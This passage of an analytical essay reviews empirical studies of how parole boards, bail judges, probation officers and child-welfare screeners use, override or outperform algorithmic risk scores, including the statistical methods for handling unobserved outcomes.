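1. Rank the 850 released people by the score.
2. Remove the riskiest until 600 remain, the number the strict member released. The score rates everyone alike here, so this means removing 250 at random.
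3. Count the rearrests among the 600 who remain. At the group's rate of 27%, there are about 162.
4. Compare that figure with the strict member's 120.

The strict member did better than the score, although the statistician estimated that they did equally well. Everyone counted had left prison, so the comparison involves no guessed outcomes.

The result still overstates the score's performance, because the lenient official had already refused 150 of the people who made threats. If the score had chosen 600 people from the full 1,000, the police would have rearrested about 192. Contraction therefore tests the score only after the lenient official has made his refusals, and it cannot test a policy that releases more people than he does. Laqueur and Copus note that this is a serious limit in parole. If the most lenient board member grants 40% of applications, the method does not directly test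 the score on the other 60%. They also could not use contraction in New York, because their data did not identify the members who decided each case.

### Ranges and sensitivity checks

A researcher can also calculate the highest and lowest possible values of the missing rearrest rate instead of estimating it. The strict member's own records leave every value possible, since anywhere from none to all of the 400 prisoners she refused might have been rearrested. Her colleague's records narrow the range to between 230 and 380 rearrests among any such 1,000 people, where 380 assumes that everyone he refused would have been rearrested. Subtracting the 120 rearrests among the people she released leaves between 110 and 260 among the 400 she refused, or 27.5% to 65%. This range includes the true rate of 50% and excludes the score's 20%.

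This calculation assumes random assignment but nothing about what either official noticed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds a similar trade-off when comparing algorithms on accuracy and fairness. If officials know things the file omits, researchers can estimate only a range, and only for certain ways of counting errors. To get a single figure, they must assume that release is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same file, and that every kind of person has some chance of release. The threats in the example violate the first assumption.

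A board that fears one terrible crime may care less about the average outcome than about the worst ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives ranges for the average loss among the worst cases and identifies which missing outcomes to collect to narrow the range most for the money spent. In parole, collecting those outcomes would mean releasing people the board wants to keep in prison.

Researchers can also impute the missing outcomes, filling them in with the score's own predictions, and then raise the predicted risks step by step to see when their conclusion fails. This sensitivity check works only if the true risks lie within the range they try. In the example, the true risk among the refused is 150% higher than the score predicts, so a check that raised the predictions by at most 100% would miss it.

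Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for cardiac arrest patients, because doctors sometimes withdraw life support before anyone can know whether the patient would have recovered. Experts could also review the files of refused prisoners, but they might be as cautious as the board, and nobody could check their answers either.

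### Randomising who sees the score

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomise whether an official sees the score's recommendation. The official still makes every decision, so researchers can run the experiment where the law would not let an algorithm decide.

Suppose officials without the score release 60 of 100 people, and 12 of those released fail. With the score, they release 70 of a similar 100, and 15 fail. Failed releases rise from 12 to 15 and successful ones from 48 to 55. Both groups should contain the same number of people who would succeed if released, so needless refusals must have fallen by seven. On balance, the score has prevented four errors, although nobody knows how many needless refusals remain. But if a failed release is four times as bad as a needless refusal, the score did harm, because three extra failures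 outweigh seven fewer needless refusals.

The method requires that cases be randomly assigned to come with or without a score, and that every case have some probability of either. The score must also affect people's later behaviour only through the official's decision. That condition might fail if a judge told a defendant about the score.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges at bail hearings were shown a score based on age and criminal history in randomly selected cases. Seeing the score's recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judges' decisions. When a judge required cash bail and the score would not have, the researchers could not observe how the person would have behaved without it, so they could calculate only a range for how accurate the score would have been alone. The range was narrow enough to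 show that the score alone would have made more errors than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. The score tended to recommend cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble without it.

D'Amour explains that these ranges are narrower than those from comparing the algorithm only with the most lenient decision-maker, because they combine outcomes from both halves of the trial. A parole board could run such a trial without releasing anyone at random. But if its members refused the same people with or without the score, the board would learn nothing about how those people would have behaved.

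*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models whose own scores determine which people's outcomes are observed. If a parole board followed every recommendation, the next version of its score would be trained on early-release outcomes only for people the previous version had recommended for release. Lenient overrides are useful, even when they turn out badly, because they provide outcomes for people who would have stayed in prison if the board had followed the score.

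### What the New York City bail studies found

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compares New York City judges' bail decisions with those an algorithm would have made. The judges had to predict what defendants would do if released, and cases reached them more or less at random. According to Laqueur and Copus, Kleinberg and colleagues trained the algorithm on defendants released by strict judges, then tested it on the larger group released by lenient ones.

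In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 42.0% without more crime. Violent crime also fell, as did the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail, and a national dataset gave similar results. These figures assume that nobody overrides the algorithm, so they are not forecasts of what judges would do with its advice. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges were treating noise as useful information.

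Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, argues that this comparison depends on strong assumptions about the judges. It assumes that they all give the same relative weight to the two kinds of error, whatever the kind of defendant, and that their private information is equally good. He proposes a test that examines each judge separately and lets both the weights and the quality of the information vary.

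The test is whether any release threshold could explain a judge's decisions. If a judge has a threshold of 40% and her predictions are accurate on average, the people she releases from any group should fail at a rate of no more than 40%, and the people she detains should have an average risk of at least 40%. Suppose the people she releases from one group fail at a rate of 50%, while those she detains from another would have failed at a rate of at most 30%. Her threshold would have to be at least 50% and at most 30%, which is impossible. Private information cannot explain this pattern, because anything she learned about a defendant would already be part of the risk she compared with her threshold.

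In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied the test to pretrial release decisions. Of the 758,027 cases between November 2008 and November 2013 that involved such a decision, they kept 569,265 and focused on the 25 judges who had heard the most. For each of these judges, they used the outcomes of people released by other judges to sort defendants into ten levels of predicted risk of missing court. At each level, they measured how often the people the judge released missed court, and used the decisions of more lenient judges to calculate the highest possible rate among those she detained.

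At least 20% of the 25 judges failed the test because their decisions responded too little to the difference between defendants with very low and very high risk. According to Rambachan, letting an algorithm decide only those extreme cases would have done at least as well as these judges, and up to 20% better on his most cautious measure of social benefit. Letting it decide every case could have done up to 25% worse than the judges, depending on the weight given to missed court dates and detention.

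However, the test needs an assumption about which facts may change a judge's threshold. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several, allowing the threshold to vary with the defendant's race alone, with race and age, or with race and whether the charge was a felony. In each case, they had to assume that nothing else in the file changed how the judge weighed the two errors. If every recorded fact could change the threshold, any pattern of decisions would be consistent with accurate prediction. The assumption is more plausible for bail than for parole, where the law lets boards pursue more aims and fear of scandal may change a member's threshold from one prisoner to the next.

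### How New York's parole releases compared with a risk ranking

Laqueur and Copus built their own risk model for New York parole instead of studying overrides of COMPAS, the commercial risk score that the board received. They trained it on 4,168 men released on parole between 2012 and 2015, using 91 variables such as age, sentence, time in prison and past arrests. Its AUC was 0.79 for predicting any arrest within three years and 0.72 for predicting an arrest for a violent felony. The model did not use records of prison discipline, treatment or release plans, so the board may have had information about risk that the model lacked.

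They looked for signs of such information in three groups of people. The table compares the model's predictions with what happened.

| Group | Outcome | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,642 people refused and heard again by the end of 2015 | Parole at the second hearing | 20% | 24% |
| 6,784 people refused and later released when their sentences ended | Violent felony arrest within three years | 9% | 11.7% |
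| 1,998 people paroled in 2017 | Any arrest within one year | 15% | 17.6% |
| The same people paroled in 2017 | Violent felony arrest within one year | 3% | 3% |

The repeat hearings give the weakest evidence. If the board had refused people because of lasting facts that the model missed, it should have paroled fewer of them than predicted at the next hearing. It paroled slightly more, but the hearings were usually two years apart, and a prisoner could have finished treatment in the meantime. Even a second refusal would not have shown that a fact the model missed was related to risk.

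Some people the board refused were released when their sentences ended, so their outcomes are known. The model predicted their overall arrest rate about right, but violent arrests were 30% more common than it predicted. These men may have been more dangerous at their last hearing, but that was typically only about nine months before their release, and Laqueur and Copus found no sign that those who waited longer were less likely to be arrested. This group excludes anyone with a life sentence, because a life sentence has no end date. Men without a maximum term made up more than a quarter of those paroled, and their crimes were often the ones for which a board might most want to punish or fear blame.

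In 2017 the board released 31% of applicants, up from an average of 20% in 2012–2015, after bad publicity and the arrival of six new members. The applicants' recorded characteristics had hardly changed, so the earlier board would probably have refused many of the extra people released. Of those paroled, 17.6% were arrested, compared with a predicted 15%. Most of them would probably have been released under the old policy too. If the extra releases accounted for the whole gap, the people in that group were about 50% more likely to be arrested than predicted.

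So the board seemed to know something about risk that the model missed. Laqueur and Copus allowed for this by assuming that the refused applicants' risk was between one and two times the model's prediction. The table gives their results for 2015. The middle column shows how many applicants the board could have released without increasing arrest rates, and the last two show the lowest arrest rates it could have achieved with the same number of releases.

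| Risk of refused people | Possible release rate | Any arrest within three years | Violent felony arrest within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model predicted | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Twice the prediction | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| What the board achieved | 20% | 33% | 6% |

Even with the risks doubled, the board could have more than doubled its releases. The possible increase shrank as the board became more lenient. In 2018, when it released 43% of applicants, it could have released almost 50% more people with the risks doubled.

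Doubling everyone's risk leaves the order of the refused prisoners unchanged, so the calculation still picks out the safest people. But the hidden facts might mostly concern people who look safe on paper, because a board would need a special reason to refuse them. Evidence from prisoners released at the end of their sentences partly addresses this concern. The model's predictions of any arrest were accurate at both low and high levels of risk, and it underestimated violence most among the higher-risk men. This evidence doesn't cover prisoners serving life, so the finding that many refused people were low risk is better supported for those with fixed maximum terms.

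The estimates also suggest that the board's choices reduced arrests only slightly. Laqueur and Copus calculate that if the board had released everyone, 35% would have been arrested within three years, compared with 31% of those it did release. The 35% figure assumes that the model's predictions are accurate, so the board may have done somewhat better than this comparison suggests.

### Inefficient ranking or other aims?

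Suppose a board knows every prisoner's risk of arrest exactly but wants to punish serious crimes. It refuses a murderer with a 2% risk and releases a burglar with a 40% risk. A researcher who ranks prisoners by risk will find that the board could have released more people with fewer arrests, even though it judged both men's risk correctly. Such a finding shows that a board's decisions do not follow predicted arrests, but it does not show that the members tried to predict arrests and failed.

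Laqueur and Copus acknowledge that they can't tell these explanations apart, and that their estimate reflects New York's law as well as its board's decisions. They suspect that the board wanted to punish people or feared a political backlash, partly because of the arrest rates among those it released. About 1% of those convicted of second-degree murder were later arrested for a violent offence, compared with almost 12% of those convicted of third-degree burglary. A board that cared only about preventing violence should have released more people convicted of murder and fewer convicted of burglary.

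This evidence is suggestive, but strict selection could explain the low arrest rate for murder, as it could in Bell's California figures. The board also did not refuse people convicted of murder more often than others. Murder cases made up 18% of grants and 13% of refusals, which implies that the board granted parole in about a quarter of murder hearings, compared with a fifth of all hearings. It may still have held these people to a stricter standard relative to their low risk.

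The bail studies come closer to showing that judges predicted wrongly, because the judges' legal task was narrower and Rambachan's test allows for some differences in their aims. A similar test for parole could compare people convicted of the same crime who had served similar terms. If a board member released higher-risk burglars while refusing lower-risk ones, the seriousness of the crime could not explain the difference. A victim's objection or a prisoner's lack of remorse might still explain it, so the researcher would need records of those too.

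## Do overrides predict better than the score?

A judge might override a score because she wants to detain more people than its designers do, or because she thinks the score is wrong about a particular defendant. She is claiming to predict better only in the second case. Angelova and colleagues separate these two reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

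### Bail judges at the same release rate

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 17% of those released miss court or are arrested again. If this failure rate would have been 14% had she released the 80% with the lowest risk scores, her choice of whom to release raised it by three percentage points. The comparison holds her release rate fixed, so a judge who is stricter than the algorithm but follows its ranking would have the same failure rate as the algorithm.

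The comparison also requires outcomes for low-scoring people whom judges detained. Angelova and colleagues estimate these from differences between judges, who received cases more or less at random. For each cut-off on the score, they plot each judge's failure rate against her release rate for people below the cut-off, then extend the line to a release rate of 100%. Many judges already release nearly everyone with a low score, so the extrapolation is short. Without the comparison between judges, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

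With it, the estimate is 90%. On average, the judges' choices raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the margin of error runs from about 40% to nearly all judges. Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% figure in their *Review of Economic Studies* article.

They also estimate that if the judges had released everyone, 14.7% would have failed, compared with 15.9% of those they did release. The judges released 83% of defendants, so by these figures only about 9% of those they detained would have failed. That would put these judges in the bottom row of the earlier table of possible boards, where the board holds the safer people. But if the 14.7% estimate is off by one point, the 9% is off by about six, so the judges may have chosen no worse than at random.

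Unlike Colorado's, their overrides leaned toward release. They released 54% of the people the algorithm would have detained and detained only 12% of those it would have released. Too much caution is therefore not the only reason overrides can be poor.

The 90% is much higher than the share of New York City judges who failed Rambachan's test, but a judge can pass that test by applying a consistent threshold and still predict worse than a formula.

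A judge might also look unskilled because she cares mainly about violence and accepts more missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues repeated the comparison using only missed court dates, only new arrests and only new arrests for violent crimes, and found similar results. When they weighted each kind of failure by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also repeated the comparison within groups of defendants, by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. At least 74% of judges did worse in every group, so a preference for certain defendants is unlikely to explain the result.

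### What marked out the better judges

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and luck does not seem to explain the differences between judges. If a judge's failure rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of her cases, it was on average 0.69 points worse in the second half.

Judges who overrode more often were no better or worse than the rest. Years of experience, political party, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor also made no measurable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

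The researchers could find out what the better judges were doing because they could read most of what the judges had read. Judges in the city usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Besides the facts behind the score, the report gave the defendant's address and telephone number, details of the charge, and any warnings from a pretrial officer, for example that the defendant threatened a victim. The weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to detain people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted failure well. They were also more likely to release people whose reports contained warnings, which did predict failure.

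The researchers then built a model of each group's habits, using only the facts that went into the score. If the judges had followed these habits mechanically, both groups would have done slightly worse than the algorithm, by about the same amount. The better judges did better than the model of their habits, so their case-by-case judgment helped. The weaker judges did worse than their model, with a failure rate 3.5 points above the algorithm's, and their habits accounted for only 0.7 of those points.

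The weaker judges also account for the harsher decisions, mentioned earlier, that followed an unrelated violent arrest. Release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the four shifts after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a violent crime while on pretrial release, and were back to normal by the fourth. The drop mostly affected people whom the algorithm would have released. It was 10 points for non-white defendants and close to zero for white ones. The failure rate among those released did not measurably improve. A different judge had usually released the defendant, so fear of blame for her own decision is not the obvious explanation, and the judge hearing the case may just have had the crime on her mind.

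The better judges may also have achieved their results partly by changing what defendants did rather than predicting it. They were 13 points more likely to require supervision and 9 points more likely to impose conditions such as drug treatment. Angelova and colleagues take this as a sign that these judges understood what defendants needed, but the supervision and treatment may themselves have prevented some failures.

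The better group is also small, and it includes every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of its members may not beat the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, calls the evidence about these judges suggestive because the sample has only 62 judges. The review also describes a laboratory study by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people who did not, but much worse than the algorithm.

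### Staff who raise or lower a risk category

Probation allows a more direct test. An officer scores each person under supervision, and the score sets a risk category that determines how closely the officer supervises them. The officer may override the category, but the person lives in the community either way. Researchers can therefore see how nearly everyone behaves, including people whose category an officer raised, so selective labels are much less of a problem than in parole or bail.

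Two Canadian studies tested overrides of the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, the instrument that West Virginia's parole board uses. They are *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) and, from Quebec, *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018). The largest study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), covers US federal probation and also summarises the Canadian results.

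| People assessed | Number | Share overridden | Direction | Accuracy after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian adults convicted of sex crimes | 1,905 | 35.1% | Mostly raised | Lower on every measure of reoffending |
| Other Canadian adults | 24,245 | 15.1% | Mostly raised | Lower on every measure of reoffending |
| Adults in Quebec | 3,646 | 6.5% | 93 raised, 144 lowered | Lower among those overridden |
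| US federal probation | 259,571 | 10.6% | Over 99% raised | AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 among those overridden |

In the 2012 study, staff raised the category of 14.9% of all the adults and lowered it for 1.6%. Wormith's group found in 2015 that overrides also reduced accuracy for both Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people. Cohen and colleagues also describe two studies of young people. In the first, staff in Canada overrode 74% of assessments of young people who had committed sexual offences and 42% of the others, always upwards, and accuracy fell. In the second, staff in Ohio overrode 7% of 11,008 assessments, and accuracy fell by so little that the drop could be due to chance.

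Quebec's staff lowered more risk categories than they raised, and their overrides still made prediction worse. Together with the bail results, this suggests that more lenient officials do not necessarily predict better than more cautious ones. However, the Quebec comparison included only 237 people.

The federal officers strongly favoured caution. They raised about 16% of the people the score put in the lowest of its four categories, and lowered 33 of the roughly 22,000 in the highest. Nearly half of all the overrides followed a policy that let officers raise people convicted of sex offences whatever their score. Officers put 93% of this group in the highest category, so the categories barely distinguished among them and the AUC fell to 0.51, about the same as tossing a coin. Many officers justified this by the need to "err on the side of caution", which is a reason to be strict whether or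 not the overrides predict well.

The 13,228 discretionary overrides are a fairer test, because officers made them for their own stated reasons. For these, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63. The table shows how many of these people were rearrested within two years, grouped first by the score's category and then by the officer's.

| Category | Rearrested, by the score's category | Rearrested, by the officer's category |
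|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| Low to moderate | 20.6% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 29.3% | 18.1% |
| High | 18.8% (32 people) | 21.7% |

Almost everyone officers placed in the low-to-moderate category had come from the low category. Their rearrest rate was 7.6%, which shows that they still behaved like low-risk people.

Closer supervision might have kept them from being rearrested, so the officers could still have been right about the danger. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate is 15.0% under both sets of categories, but that doesn't answer the objection, because both sets contain the same people and must have the same rate. A better answer is that if these people had really been as risky as those whom the score rated low to moderate, moving up one category would have had to cut their rearrest rate by almost two-thirds. Supervision may have prevented some arrests, but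 probably not that many.

Over half of the reasons officers gave repeated facts already in the score, most often drug problems, so the officers were counting those facts twice. Colorado's parole board members may do the same when they cite an unfinished treatment programme. Some other reasons had nothing to do with risk. About 9% of the discretionary overrides cited electronic location monitoring, which means more work for the officer but does not make the person more dangerous.

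Cohen and colleagues still advise against banning overrides, because officers who could not override a category might fill in the assessment to get the category they wanted, which would be harder to detect. They recommend using overrides sparingly, and cite suggestions from designers of such instruments that the override rate should stay below 10%, or even below 2–3%.

### What Georgia's parole board knew

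A parole board in Georgia seemed to know which prisoners were riskier. Kuziemko (2013), in *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?*, asks whether the board set later release dates for people who were more likely to reoffend. Normally nobody can tell, because prisoners leave on the date the board sets. If those with later dates reoffend less, the board may have misjudged their risk, or the extra time in prison may have reduced it.

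In a mass release in 1981, Georgia freed hundreds of prisoners before the dates the parole board had recommended, so people with different recommended terms served the same time. For example, two men might each have left after 12 months, although the board had meant to hold one for 14 months and the other for 24. If men like the second reoffend more often, the board had information about risk when it set the dates. Kuziemko found that among people who had served the same time, those with longer recommended terms were more likely to reoffend.

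The finding supports error correction, but it comes from comparing the board with a system of fixed sentences, so it does not show that the board could predict better than a risk score. A board that only read each prisoner's criminal record would also have set later dates for riskier people. To show that the board's judgement improved on the score, a researcher would have to compare people who had the same score and had served the same time.

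A later reform provides indirect support. From 1998, Georgia required people convicted of certain crimes to serve at least 90% of their sentences, which left the board almost no say in when they got out. These prisoners then broke more prison rules, completed fewer rehabilitation programmes and reoffended more after release than prisoners the reform did not cover. Kuziemko argues that prisoners had been working towards early release because the board rewarded lower risk. They would have had no reason to make that effort if they thought its decisions were random. A risk score based only on facts prisoners cannot change could not give them a reason to make it either, so human judgement may be useful in parole even where it predicts no better than a score.

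She also estimates that each extra month in prison lowered the chance of returning within three years by 1.3 percentage points. If that held in New York, the later arrests of people denied parole would understate the risk they had posed at their hearings, but Laqueur and Copus found no sign of this effect there.

### Call screeners and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. A tool gives each case a score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores, and the staff did not know which ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have given.

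Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Their overrides undid some of the damage from the tool's fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues relate this to two opposite habits found in earlier research. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated recommendation, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgement even when the evidence shows the algorithm is more accurate. A person with either habit would follow or reject scores without much regard to whether they were right, but the Allegheny staff could at least partly tell right scores from wrong ones.

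"Wrong" here means different from what the tool would have calculated without the fault, so the study does not show that staff could improve on a score that was working properly. Noticing that a score is far too low for a family with a long record of reports is easier than ranking families more accurately than a good model does. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two reasons to let people override a rule: errors in the data and unusual facts about a case. The Allegheny study is good evidence for the first. The bail and probation studies are less encouraging about the second, which is the broken-leg argument. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* also describes research by Dhami and Ayton, who accurately reproduced British bail decisions with simple rules that used only a few facts. Officials who decide that way are unlikely to notice a rare fact that matters.

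### Information, feedback and blame

The helpful overrides differed from the rest most clearly in drawing on useful information that the score lacked. The Allegheny staff could compare the number on the screen with what they knew about the family. The better bail judges used warnings that the algorithm ignored, while federal officers often repeated what the score already contained. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar finding that seeing an algorithm's predictions improved radiologists' diagnoses, on average, only when they also received contextual information about the patient. But information alone was not enough, since the weaker judges had the same written reports as the better ones and paid attention to the wrong parts.

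Feedback might teach them which parts matter. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the characteristics of people who failed after release. None of these studies tested that, and the available evidence is indirect. More experienced judges were no better, so judges seem to learn little from experience without organised feedback. Probation officers see how the people they supervise turn out, but their overrides still reduced accuracy. An officer who raises someone's risk category and then sees no new arrest can credit closer supervision, so even full feedback may not show her that she was wrong.

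The evidence about blame is weaker still. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing election detained more people with no clear gain in safety, which suggests that pressure does not improve their choices. But the Allegheny staff still caught some of the faulty scores, even though they could expect severe criticism if they dismissed a call about a child who was later hurt. None of these studies compares officials who had the same information and feedback but faced different amounts of blame.

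If only a few officials make good overrides, an agency could let those few override and require the others to follow the score. But those few are hard to identify. Angelova and colleagues can estimate the share of judges who beat the algorithm, though their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show which ones do. They also suggest giving the algorithm the facts that the better judges use. Agencies could do that without ranking judges, and every defendant would benefit from what the better judges had noticed.

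## Field studies of what officials do when they are given a score

Officials can override a score badly and still decide better with it than without it. To test this, researchers need to compare similar cases that officials decided with and without the score. A slow software project in Pennsylvania, a new law in Kentucky and a planned experiment in Wisconsin each allowed this comparison.

Pennsylvania's parole board received a new prediction, while Kentucky's bail judges already had a prediction and received a recommendation based on it. Albright points out that the same prediction can lead to many different recommendations, depending on where the designer sets the cut-off.

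### Pennsylvania's late forecasts

After two parolees shot and killed two police officers, Governor Edward Rendell called in September 2008 for a review of Pennsylvania's parole system. By January, another parolee had committed two more murders. The federal government later paid for a better forecasting tool. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) evaluates that tool, which Berk had helped to build.

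The tool is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each sort prisoners by a series of questions about their records. Each tree predicts one of three outcomes: arrest for a violent crime, arrest for another crime, or no arrest. The most common prediction becomes the forecast. The board also sees a reliability rating of low, medium or high, based on how much the trees agree. The forecast does not recommend release or refusal, but it reflects some of the board's values. Members chose how heavily to weigh each kind of forecasting error, according to a note in the journal version, *An impact assessment of machine learning risk forecasts on parole board decisions* (Berk, 2017).

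Staff phased in the forecasts between July and December 2012, and some came too late for the prisoner's parole interview. If the delay had nothing to do with the prisoner, the late cases show what the board would have done without forecasts. Berk tested this by comparing prisoners with timely and late forecasts across 35,842 cases. The two groups were alike in age, race and prison misconduct. But 54% of the timely group were serving time for a violent crime, against 34% of the late group, because staff had given violent cases priority. The timely group also had fewer previous convictions, 3.8 on average against 5.3, a gap Berk does not discuss.

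He then looked at 14,283 people having their first hearing. The board paroled 62% of those without a forecast and 58% of those with one. About half of that difference may come from the extra violent cases. Across all hearings, the board paroled 52% of people convicted of violent crimes and 62% of the rest, so having 20 percentage points more violent cases would lower a group's parole rate by about two points even if the forecasts had no effect.

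The table divides first hearings by the prisoner's current offence, the forecast and its reliability. Each cell gives the share paroled when the forecast came too late, then the share paroled when the board had it. The table omits low-reliability forecasts because parole rates did not clearly vary with them.

| Current offence and reliability | Violent arrest forecast | Other arrest forecast | No arrest forecast |
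|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent, high | 54% → 39% | 51% → 52% | 70% → 73% |
| Non-violent, medium | 55% → 51% | 59% → 54% | 70% → 69% |
| Violent, high | 40% → 41% | 47% → 45% | 58% → 60% |
| Violent, medium | 61% → 43% | 45% → 41% | 56% → 61% |

The board was already making many of the same distinctions as the tool. In the top row, it paroled 70% of the people with a forecast of no arrest and 54% of those with a forecast of violence, although it had not seen the forecasts. The board and the tool used much the same facts, such as conduct in prison and the Level of Service Inventory score.

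Berk sees no evidence here that the forecasts changed the overall pattern of releases. But the largest differences are in two of the four groups with violent forecasts, where the parole rate was 15 and 18 points lower when the board had the forecast. When the forecast was no arrest, the rate was at most five points higher. Officials who fear blame might well act on a warning more readily than on reassurance. However, the rate was no lower in another of the violent-forecast groups, and some of these groups may be small.

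### Did the board release different people?

The release rate could have stayed steady even if the forecasts changed who got out, so Berk estimated how the board would have decided 5,153 late cases if it had had the forecasts. He trained a model to imitate the board's decisions in cases with forecasts, then applied it to the late cases. The model projected parole for 48% of the people the board had refused and refusal for 17% of those it had paroled.

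This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Berk's models of the board matched its actual decisions only about 70% of the time. If the board paroled 62% of the people in the late cases, the projected reversals make up about 29% of those cases. A model that is wrong 30% of the time would produce about that many apparent reversals even if the forecasts had changed nothing. The lean towards release could also be an artefact, since such models tend to over-predict the more common outcome. The projection implies a parole rate of about 70%, but the board paroled only 58% of people when it had forecasts. Berk warns readers not to take the figures literally.

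He found a clearer change in rearrests. He fitted a trend to arrests under supervision during the two years after release for 10,381 people paroled from 2011 to 2013, then looked for an abrupt change in late 2012, when most cases began to have forecasts. Compared with no arrest, the odds of a non-violent arrest fell by 19% and the odds of a violent arrest by 34%. Those odds had been about 0.48 and 0.05 just before the change, so the share of people arrested fell from about 35% to about 30%.

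Berk describes the fall in rearrests from 35% to 30% as roughly half the reduction he had projected if the board relied only on the forecasts. But he had projected a fall from 58% to 27%, a cut of about half, whereas the actual cut was about a seventh. The board therefore achieved closer to a quarter of the projected reduction.

Even the smaller reduction is hard to explain, given how little the board's decisions changed. Suppose the board used to release 62 of every 100 applicants, and the police arrested about 21 of them. If it now releases 58, and all four of the extra refusals are people who would have been arrested, the police arrest about 17 of the 58, or 30%. Refusing more people could therefore explain the whole fall only if the board chose those four perfectly. Otherwise, it must also have released safer people in place of a good many riskier ones, and the main evidence for that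 is the doubtful projection. Berk admits that the reduction may seem too good to be true, but replies that the data on decisions come only from the months when the forecasts were new, while the data on arrests cover a longer period.

The comparison also assumes that nothing else lowered arrests in late 2012. Berk tried four starting dates between October and January and got similar results, which suggests that his findings don't depend on the exact date, but any other change in those months could also have produced the fall. When he allowed the trend to curve, the estimates stayed about the same size but became far less precise. In the working paper, Berk wrote that he knew of no other reform at the time. In the journal version, he acknowledged that a reviewer had suggested one, the Justice Reinvestment Initiative, a programme of changes to prison and parole policy.

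The forecasts also came with a substantial effort to teach board members about risk, which alone might have improved their decisions. Berk's evidence gives no sign that the forecasts made the public less safe. It is plausible that they led the board to make better decisions, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

### A lenient recommendation in Kentucky

Kentucky's bail law of June 2011, House Bill 463, was a response to a decade of rising prison numbers. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson was the first to study its effects, in 2018. Albright tries to isolate one of the law's several changes, the recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail.

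The state's risk score added up points for facts such as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear in court. Totals of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. An officer telephoned the judge with the level but not the points. The law recommended release without money bail for defendants who scored low or moderate, about 90% of the total. Judges had been granting it in only 32% of cases. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14.

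Albright uses about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. She compares low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to the high-risk group, from a base of 31%. It rose at every score from 0 to 13.

The estimate of 30–40% given earlier, for cases near the cut-off, comes from a second comparison:

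1. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. But they also had a different risk label and were less likely to have an earlier felony conviction.
2. Both of those differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting it leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.
3. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. Albright checks this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases.
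4. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off avoided money bail, which turns those few points into a large relative increase.

The 80% figure is rough, since the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 could be due to chance. The data also cover less than three months before the law, because the state had changed the way it calculated the score in March. The law, which ran to about 150 pages, also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright excludes offences that no longer led to arrest.

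A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a liberal legal organisation, concludes that Kentucky's reform had little or no effect on how many people were incarcerated. The two findings are compatible, because a defendant who can afford money bail goes home anyway. For example, if judges become noticeably more lenient and 15 more people in every 100 avoid money bail, but 12 of them would have paid it, only three more people leave jail. The brief also found that judges varied widely in how closely they followed the tool, so the statewide average describes few of them well.

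### Did the recommendation give judges cover?

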